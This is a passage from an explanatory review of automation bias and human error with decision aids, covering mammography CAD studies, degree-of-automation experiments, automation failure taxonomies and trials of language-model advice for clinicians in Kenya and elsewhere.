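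This is a large difference, but it comes from only five cancers, and the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with prompts included twice as many radiologists (12 compared with six), so poorer qualifications are an unlikely explanation. That group also recalled fewer correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so its members may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But the gap between the groups was nine percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, so general reluctance probably explains only part of the difference.

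The readers also had no warning that the software would do so much worse than in the trial, and some did not notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the trial. Five found the prompts more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

In a later study, described by Alberdi and colleagues, Taplin and colleagues (2006) avoided comparing different people by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, the radiologists found more of the visible cancers that it marked but fewer of those that it did not. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the label's prediction was wrong for unmarked cancers, at least under test conditions.

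### Which readers the prompts helped

The average result of the British trial hid effects in both directions. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) re-examined the readers' written reports on 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. The software had correctly marked 48 of the 82 visible signs of these cancers. With the prompts on, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to identify a correctly marked sign as suspicious, but 3.7 points less likely to identify one of the other 34. Across all 82 signs, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

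Readers were also 4.9 percentage points more likely to call a harmless area suspicious when the software marked it. In about 13.5% of recalls for these cancers, with or without prompts, the reader had picked out a harmless area and missed the cancer. Those decisions would count as correct in a trial that measures only recalls.

Povyakalo and colleagues then examined which readers the prompts helped and which they hindered. They rated each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, and each cancer by how many readers missed it without prompts. With prompts, the 44 lower-rated readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points. The six highest-rated readers' recall rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 89.

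The second result is less certain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line between readers after seeing where the effect changed direction. They also picked out the best readers by their scores without prompts, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. Without prompts, these six had recalled 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the others. If that lead was all luck, they would have lost about 11 points anyway. The researchers thought this effect had little influence on their results. Their 2008 analysis, which rated readers on both sessions combined, also suggested that prompts made the best readers worse on moderately difficult signs. The software plausibly hindered some very good readers, but the 14.5-point figure is probably too high.

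### Why reader and software errors cannot be multiplied

If a reader and a computer each missed 10% of cancers and their errors were independent, only 1% of cancers would be missed by both. The actual share is probably higher, because a faint cancer in dense tissue is hard for both to detect.

The trial data below show how much this matters. The reader figures are for the 44 lower-rated readers without prompts. The last row is the product of the two rates in each column.

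| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers | All 60 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader misses the cancer | 10.2% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
| Software fails to mark it | 8 of 45 (17.8%) | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Both fail, if independent | 1.8%, or 0.8 cancers | 51.9%, or 7.8 cancers | 8.0%, or 4.8 cancers |

Multiplying the overall miss rates suggests that the reader and the software would both miss about 4.8 of the 60 cancers. Doing this separately for the easier and harder cancers gives 0.8 + 7.8 = 8.6, almost 80% more. Even 8.6 is probably too low, because some cancers within each group are harder than others. Povyakalo and colleagues give slightly different totals for the software elsewhere in their paper, but the pattern is the same.

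The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change what the reader does. If the absence of a prompt raised a reader's chance of missing a harder cancer from 71% to 80%, the expected number of shared misses would rise from 8.6 to 9.6. Readers can also reject correct prompts. Radiologists in a University of Chicago study dismissed 70% of them, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*.

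Alberdi and colleagues conclude from this correlation that designers should make software best at detecting the cancers that people tend to miss, even if its average accuracy stays the same. If the ImageChecker had marked the eight easier cancers it missed, the expected number of cancers missed by both the software and the reader would have fallen by only 0.8. Marking eight more of the harder cancers would have reduced it by 5.7.

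### Different causes need different safeguards

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that complacency is too simple an explanation for missed cancers like these. A reader who distrusts the software can make the same error for other reasons. Designers often attribute these errors to complacency and respond with training or a warning.

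The absence of a prompt is evidence that a mammogram is normal. If the software puts at least one prompt on 90% of mammograms with cancer and on 50% of normal ones, a mammogram with no prompts has a fifth of the usual odds of cancer (10% divided by 50%). A reader who notices a faint shadow and sees no prompt therefore has some reason to be less worried. But the software is most likely to miss the cancers that are hardest to see, so a missing prompt is least reassuring for the shadows that a reader is unsure about.

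Readers can also change their threshold for recalling a woman without reversing a decision. A reader working alone might recall a borderline case to be safe. With the software, the same reader might first record "no recall", knowing that the prompts are still to come. If no prompt appears, that decision stands. The reader has followed the instructions but would have recalled the woman without the software.

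The table sets out these and other mechanisms with a safeguard for each. Most of the safeguards are ones that Alberdi and colleagues suggest.

| What happens to the reader | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Searches less | Stops looking sooner when there are no prompts | Hide the prompts until the reader has marked every feature worth considering |
| Treats a missing prompt as evidence | Notices a shadow, then dismisses it because the software did not mark it | Forbid changes from "recall" to "no recall" after the prompts appear, or teach readers how much weight to give a missing prompt |
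| Shifts the threshold | Puts "no recall" for a borderline case and waits for the prompts | Compare first decisions with those the reader makes when no prompts will follow, and adjust the software to mark more borderline cancers |
| Has too much to process | Spends so long on false prompts that there is less time for the rest of the image | Reduce false prompts, and leave out prompts on features the reader has already marked |
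| Stops believing the prompts | Dismisses a correct prompt because obviously false ones surround it | Reduce false prompts, and let the reader ask why the software marked an area |

A safeguard against one mechanism can fail against another. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the prompts may make them search more thoroughly, but it doesn't correct a shifted threshold, because the shift already affects the decision they record. It could also make matters worse for a reader who is already short of time.

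An analyst using SHERPA could have correctly predicted "reader does not recall a woman with cancer" from the task steps alone, but that prediction would not have helped a designer choose between these safeguards. The list of mechanisms is more useful here, although the researchers drew it up after seeing the results. They could not tell which mechanism caused most of the errors, and called for research on how to forecast this for a new system.

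Warnings may still help if they are strong enough. In the experiments reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD had no effect at first, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance. The result held when cancers were rarer. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest adding a few cases with known software errors to readers' normal work, so that readers keep seeing examples of what the software misses, but they acknowledge that this would be controversial.

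### Wrong suggestions from newer AI

In ordinary clinics, the early software did not reliably produce the gain that the FDA had described. Some studies found that detection rose significantly. But Alberdi and colleagues describe one of the largest studies, in which Fenton and colleagues (2007) reviewed decisions on more than 200,000 women at 43 centres and found a negligible improvement in detection and an increase in recalls and biopsies.

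Newer AI systems can rate a whole mammogram as well as mark areas on it, so a reader can copy a wrong judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 test of this by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

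| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect considerably, but very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers told Inside Precision Medicine after the study that they had expected wrong AI predictions to affect readers. They correctly predicted the kind of error, though this was easy to do after two decades of research on automation bias.

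The percentages are a poor guide to how often such errors would occur in a clinic. A system that was wrong about 30% of the time would probably not stay in use, and readers who saw its errors every day might become more careful. A wrong rating also does not always change a patient's care. Another simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, grouped ratings 1 and 2 as benign and 4 and 5 as malignant, so moving from 1 to 2 did not count as an error. It recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which can overstate the problem because some trainees would have made the same mistake without the AI.

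Specialists now expect these errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes automation bias as well known and cites research on mammography. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that if AI sorts mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, a reader whose list contains an unusually high share of cancers may change their threshold without realising it.

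### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on modern AI in routine screening comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of mammogram reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect suspicious areas.

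| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after screening had missed them, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI-supported screening therefore detected a larger share of cancers without increasing false alarms, and reduced the radiologists' workload. The improvement of 6.7 percentage points is close to the eight points the FDA described in 1998, although the software and workflow were very different.

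The rates imply that screening missed about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Since screening with AI found about 80 more cancers but only about 11 fewer appeared later, many of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within the trial's follow-up of about two years. Finding them early may save lives, or may lead to treatment some women did not need, and the detection rate cannot distinguish between the two.

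### When the total improves but some errors get worse

The Swedish results are compatible with the experiments in which readers followed wrong output, as an invented example with similar totals shows. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 80 of the cancers correctly.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers that the AI marks | 65 | 76 |
| 20 cancers that the AI does not mark | 9 | 5 |
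| All 100 cancers | 74 | 81 |

The prompts help readers find 11 more of the marked cancers, but the lack of prompts leads them to miss four more of the unmarked ones, so the programme finds seven more overall. An experiment that used mostly unmarked cancers, as Alberdi and colleagues' did, would show the harm but not the larger benefit.

A prediction of harm therefore has to specify what will get worse. A prediction that AI would reduce the share of cancers detected in Swedish screening would have been wrong, but readers may still have missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, which overall detection rates would not reveal.

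Researchers could test it by running the same AI on the comparison group's stored images. They could then pick out the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked in each group and compare how many the radiologists found. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. But if the AI had sent most of these cancers to a single radiologist, a lower detection rate in the AI group could be due to the lack of a second reader as much as to the lack of a prompt.

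The split also matters to patients, because the prompts help some women and harm others. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. A health authority that checked only the total in the example would see seven more cancers found and have no reason to ask whether the women whose cancers readers now missed had anything in common.

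## Degrees of automation: a general prediction about rare failures

Many human-factors researchers expect automation's benefits and harms, like those seen in mammography, to grow as a machine takes over more of a person's work. A designer could apply this prediction to a new aid without listing the steps of the task or interviewing anyone who does it.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

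| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software highlights an abnormal kidney result |
| Analysing it | Software estimates how quickly the patient's kidneys will clear a drug |
| Choosing an action | Software suggests a lower dose |
| Acting | An infusion pump delivers the lower dose |

A decision aid can do everything up to suggesting the dose, but a system that also sets the pump by itself is more than a decision aid.

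A machine can do more or less at each stage. When a dose has to be chosen, software might list several options, recommend one, or apply its own choice unless the doctor vetoes it. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more at one stage or also takes over a later stage. Some pairs of designs can't be ranked this way. If one program makes a firm diagnosis and leaves treatment to the doctor, while another leaves the diagnosis to the doctor and lists possible treatments, neither is clearly more automated.

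### Why failures should get worse

A more capable machine makes routine work faster and more accurate, and leaves the person with less to do. People then turn their attention to other tasks and lose track of what the machine is doing and why. If it fails, they have to work out what is going on before they can respond. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The loss of understanding should be greatest once the machine chooses the action, because people understand a situation better when they have had to decide what to do about it.

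Suppose a hospital tries two versions of the invented kidney alert on 10,000 orders each, and the software uses an outdated blood result in 10 orders in each trial. One version shows the patient's kidney function and leaves the dose to the doctor. The other suggests a dose, which saves 30 seconds per order. If doctors catch eight of the ten errors with the simpler version and five with the more automated one, the more automated version saves about 83 hours of doctors' time but lets through three more wrong doses. The hospital can use the general prediction to anticipate this kind of trade-off, but not to estimate how many more wrong doses will get through, or whether any will.

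### Eighteen experiments, mostly with students

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. All but four used students as participants.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. From the two rankings they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time, and 0 if there is no trend. They then averaged the results:

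| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Main task, after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the system) | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The averages are all in the predicted direction, but the evidence for better routine work is much stronger than the evidence for worse failures. Tau measures how consistently performance changed, not by how much. An experiment in which people responded two seconds more slowly after a breakdown could score −1, the same as one in which they lost control of the system.

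The most striking average for performance after a breakdown, −0.90, came from six experiments in which the more automated condition went from analysing information to choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. But their table of individual results gives a figure for performance after a breakdown in only two of those experiments, both run by the same three researchers, two of whom also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The danger may well begin when automation chooses the action, but this evidence is thin support for a design rule.

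The definition of failure also limits how far the result applies to decision aids. "After the automation broke down" means that the machine stopped helping altogether and people had to do the job by hand. When an aid gives wrong advice or misses a problem, its user gets no such signal that it has failed. Onnasch and colleagues counted omission and commission errors under situation awareness instead. In that category, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

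One of the 18, a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, was closer to a test of a decision aid. It gave airline pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft, which helped their performance when its information was accurate and hurt it when the information was wrong. The flight-planning experiment, which was not among the 18, also fits the prediction, since more pilots accepted the poor route as the tool did more of the planning.

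### Tests with nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the prediction would hold for professionals doing realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a response to another researcher, they identified the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not used students. Only one of these had a result for performance after a breakdown, and it showed no effect.

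In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four of their own older studies from nuclear plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, simulator logs, videos and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant's state, and asked experts to examine 17 likely episodes. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

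Two of the other studies varied how much of a written procedure a computer carried out. In the first, run on a French simulator, more automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. This is weak evidence against the trade-off, because most participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the computer.

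The later study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), was a better test. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator, using a manual version of the procedure system and three increasingly automated ones. They first tested the plant's pressure-relief valves, one of which stuck open. They should have closed a second valve to block the leak. The same fault returned when the researchers added a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown.

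More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault or change their workload. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators' opinions fit the prediction, since they found the more automated versions harder to cooperate with and felt less involved.

### The objection that the aid never failed

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, raised five objections ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The most important is that the prediction concerns failures of the automation, such as suggesting a wrong step, but in this experiment a valve failed. The procedure system was there to help the crew deal with such problems, so more help might be expected to improve the crew's response.

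Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators after each scenario how important various plant readings had been. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They criticised the small number of crews, the lack of any measure of routine performance, and the little weight given to the operators' own opinions.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance, which partly answers the complaint about numbers. They also noted, fairly, that the meta-analysis had itself used indirect measures of awareness. But more data of the same kind cannot show what would have happened if the procedure system had given the crew a wrong instruction.

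The experiment differed from the typical one in the meta-analysis in at least three ways at once:

| | Typical experiment in the meta-analysis | Main nuclear experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students with brief training | Licensed crews |
| Task | Simplified laboratory tasks, often several at once | Realistic plant procedures and disturbances |
| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |

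Any of these could explain the different results. Experienced operators may understand the plant's state better however much the computer does, and colleagues can catch each other's mistakes. Or the trade-off may apply to operators as much as to students, but only when the aid is wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could give licensed crews the same procedure system at each degree of automation and have it recommend a wrong step. Until someone does, a designer can reasonably worry about wrong advice from a highly automated aid, but has little basis for assuming that more automation will make users worse at handling every kind of fault.

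Jamieson and Skraaning also raise a more practical objection: designers may be unable to say how automated a real system is. For a 1998 study, experts had sorted six nuclear scenarios into high and low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce this from records of which automatic devices had been active, how often and for how long, they found that they could justify almost any classification. They also quote a 2013 report on several airlines that gave pilots a fixed scale of automation levels and later abandoned it, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a scale.

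### What counts as an automation failure

The stuck valve also stopped the procedure system from moving on, because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew lost the computer's help even though it was working as designed. Whether this counts as an automation failure depends on the definition, which can be narrow enough to include only breakdowns or broad enough to include anything the automation does that surprises its user. Researchers who choose different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the same experiment tests the lumberjack effect or is irrelevant to it.

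Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a definition between these extremes, drawing on three sets of events in aviation. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus suddenly pitched down after a computer sent data with the wrong label, and brief false readings of the angle of attack got past the checks meant to reject them. In 2009 the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 cut the power too early on the approach to Amsterdam, as if the plane were about to touch down, while the autopilot kept the plane on its descent path until it stalled. The third set was the 737 MAX accidents. In all of these events, automatic functions worked as programmed but did something dangerous because they had received false information.

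Their taxonomy has three categories of automation failure. Elementary failures are isolated faults, such as a loss of power. Systemic failures arise from the way sensors, software and automatic functions work together, as in the three aviation cases. Interaction breakdowns come from a poor fit between the automation and its users, such as a hidden mode. The researchers put poor training, excessive workload and similar problems in a separate group.

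*Framing Automation and Human Error*, by Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), offers an alternative based on Rasmussen's skill, rule and knowledge levels. They compare an autopilot that holds a course to human skill, and software that acts when certain conditions are met to rule-following. In their account, current automation has no equivalent of knowledge-based reasoning, so people have to supply it. A person who saw the false sensor reading on the MAX would have noticed that the aircraft was supposedly stalling while it climbed normally, and would have suspected the sensor. MCAS could only check whether its conditions were met. Boeing has since increased these from three to five, including a requirement that the two sensors agree, but the software still cannot evaluate whether its action makes sense.

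Van Paassen and colleagues divide failures into four classes. Basic failures are faults in sensors, hardware, calculation or power. Design-induced failures occur when the equipment works but its designers did not foresee the situation. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in 2024, for example, the cockpit door opened automatically, as intended, and blocked a lavatory door. Coordination failures occur when people cannot see or understand what the automation is doing. Systemic failures occur when several automatic functions interfere with one another or compete for the user's attention.

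The two lists overlap, but they can direct a designer to different problems. Applied to the kidney alert, they might work like this:

| Failure | Skraaning and Jamieson | Van Paassen and colleagues | Possible user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software crashes | Elementary | Basic | Doctor out of practice miscalculates the dose |
| Blood analyser sends a false result | Systemic | Basic | Doctor accepts a plausible but wrong dose |
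| Software assumes stable kidneys in a patient who is getting worse | Systemic | Design-induced | Doctor unaware of the assumption accepts too high a dose |
| Software stops checking without saying so | Interaction breakdown | Coordination | Doctor takes the lack of an alert as approval |

Both taxonomies classify what goes wrong with the machine rather than what the user does next, so a designer has to work out the last column. The taxonomies would be useful for filling in the "failure" column of an FMEA table or choosing scenarios for a trial. For instance, a team that had tested only a crash would see that it also needed to test a false blood result. Researchers need such reminders too. Kanaan and Donmez applied Skraaning and Jamieson's categories to 93 failure events in studies of automated driving, and found only two studies that had used a systemic failure.

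No one has yet shown that either taxonomy can predict errors with a new system. Van Paassen and colleagues expect theirs to help designers but report no test of it. Skraaning and Jamieson intended theirs mainly for planning experiments, and acknowledge that they do not yet have evidence that people respond differently to its categories. They have begun simulator studies to test whether systemic failures cause operators trouble.

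### Predicting whether a pilot will notice

Some researchers have tried to predict numbers as well as the direction of an effect. With support from NASA, Wickens and another group developed N-SEEV, a computer model of whether pilots notice unexpected events, and published a test of it in 2009. The simulated pilot looks more often at places that stand out, change frequently or show important information, and less often at places that take more effort to look at. In the model, the chance of noticing an event depends on how conspicuous it is and how far it is from where the pilot is looking.

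As a simplified example, suppose a mode display flashes long enough for a pilot to make ten glances, and each glance has a 10% chance of landing on it. The chance of missing the change is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If moving the display raises the chance per glance to 20%, the miss rate falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A designer could compare the two layouts this way before building either.

To test the full model, the researchers collected miss rates from 25 earlier studies in realistic cockpit simulators. The conditions they compared differed in factors such as whether pilots had reason to expect the event and whether they had a head-up display, which projects information onto their view ahead. The correlation between predicted and observed miss rates was 0.73, so the model accounted for about half of the variation. It predicted the miss rates to within 14% in six conditions, and to within 7% in four of those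 six.

This is a better record than most of the nuclear estimates have, but the task was easier. The pilots' results were already in print, so the predictions were not blind, and pilots missed the events often enough for a simulator study to measure. The model also covers only noticing, but some pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator and in the flight-planning experiment looked at the right information and still misjudged the situation.

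## Language-model advice for clinicians: errors foreseen and errors found in use

Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, have missed some of a decision aid's warnings and read others without acting on them. The aid, AI Consult, uses a large language model, a program that generates text and can comment on almost any medical note. Penda's older software gave reminders only for the common conditions that someone had written rules for.

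Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. AI Consult checks the officer's notes for mistakes, but the officer makes every decision.

### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

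- Green is a tick that means no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians at 15 clinics and ran it silently for the others to record which alerts they would have seen. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

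The study is good evidence that the software improved what clinicians wrote down, but weaker evidence about patients' health, because the raters saw only notes and often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The ratings also reveal how often the software missed problems:

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
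|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were informative, but physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the visits with a green result for treatment. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians were waiting in case an alert appeared. The tick solved that problem, but it could encourage omission errors if clinicians take it as approval.

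### Serious alerts left unresolved

Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the software's last response on any part of it was red. At first this happened in 35–40% of visits in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were hardly more likely to resolve the problems than those who could not. Later the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

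Between these two measurements, Penda made the software faster and more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Penda made several changes within a few weeks, so the study's results do not show how much of the effect came from the coaching and how much from the faster software.

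The rate is also an imperfect target because a clinician can clear a red alert by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. But physicians also found fewer treatment errors, so clinicians were probably doing more than adding notes to clear alerts.

### What Penda foresaw and what it found in use

Korom and colleagues describe extensive testing but not a written list of predicted user errors, so nobody can count hits and misses as in the landing study. Their account does reveal when Penda became aware of each problem:

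| Problem | When Penda found it | Closest older category |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians ignore alerts because there are too many | Anticipated in the design | Disuse |
| Advice arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient | Testing before release | Too late |
| Acknowledging one alert triggers another before the clinician has finished typing | Testing before release | Too early |
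| Advice slows down when many clinicians use the software at once | Watching clinicians at work after release | Too late |
| Clinicians write their notes after the patient has gone to collect medicines | Coaching after release | Too late |
| Clinicians leave sound red alerts unresolved | Use of an earlier version, then again after release | Disuse |

An analyst could have listed "advice read too late" in a SHERPA table before release. To predict how often it would happen, the analyst would have needed to know that some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit and that the system slowed down under load. Penda learned about the delays by watching clinicians work, which is also how researchers found the workarounds in hospital prescribing.

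Penda was less successful at predicting harm. In 2024 its quality team audited 100 cases from the earlier version, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. One case had too few notes to assess, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for a study by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

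If the true rate had been 7.8% in both reviews, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The reviewers may have used different standards, or the cases or the software may have changed. Either way, the small audit was a poor guide to what an outside panel would find.

Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the reviewed visits, so they were hardly accepting everything. But more than half of the harmful recommendations still ended up in the notes. (Some of these may have matched what the clinician already planned to do.)

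Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the 2025 study, and the software's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. In three, clinicians with access to AI Consult had not seen or followed alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these three concerned an infant who died during the first month, when red alerts did not always display. As with hospital incident databases, a lack of reports of harmful advice is only weak evidence that such advice was rare.

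### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 Penda clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included patients returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

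Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the software reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the result was also compatible with a small increase. They designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Experts again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the software.

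The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

The trial added no incentives to use the software. Its figures are not directly comparable with the "left in red" rate, but they suggest that clinicians still disregarded a lot of good advice. A forecast focused on blind trust in AI would have missed this disregard of good advice, which was the more common problem at Penda.

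### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Blind trust is still a danger, as researchers expected. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, predicted that clinical language models would cause errors of commission through automation bias, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient with a related infection. The registration of *Trust or Verify?*, a Pakistani trial, listed automation bias as the effect to be measured.

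That trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

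| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The adjusted difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received unaltered advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Twenty hours of training was not a sufficient safeguard, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

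A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested another safeguard on 72 physicians trained in using AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer. The researchers calculated the ratings from evaluations by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The safeguard looks useful, but the ratings can also be wrong, and a green light on a bad answer might make physicians more likely to accept it.

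Both trials, like the mammography test with simulated AI, included wrong advice too often to predict an error rate for a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to a realistic test before deployment. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant made its own mistakes. The researchers had predicted that it would improve accuracy but also lead doctors to repeat its errors.

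Doctors included the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations, up from 62%. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 39% of the time if the researchers had hidden it. The difference is in the predicted direction but could be due to chance. If the researchers had not hidden some suggestions, they might have attributed all of the matching errors to the assistant.

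### Rejecting correct advice

In a trial with kidney specialists and other clinicians, the main problem was again that participants rejected good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, 53 of whom saw GPT-5's suggestions after giving their own answers. These 53 listed the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. GPT-5 alone listed it in 77.1%.

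When participants were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases. One of 69 correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right. If so, one in 69 understates how often wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct answer.

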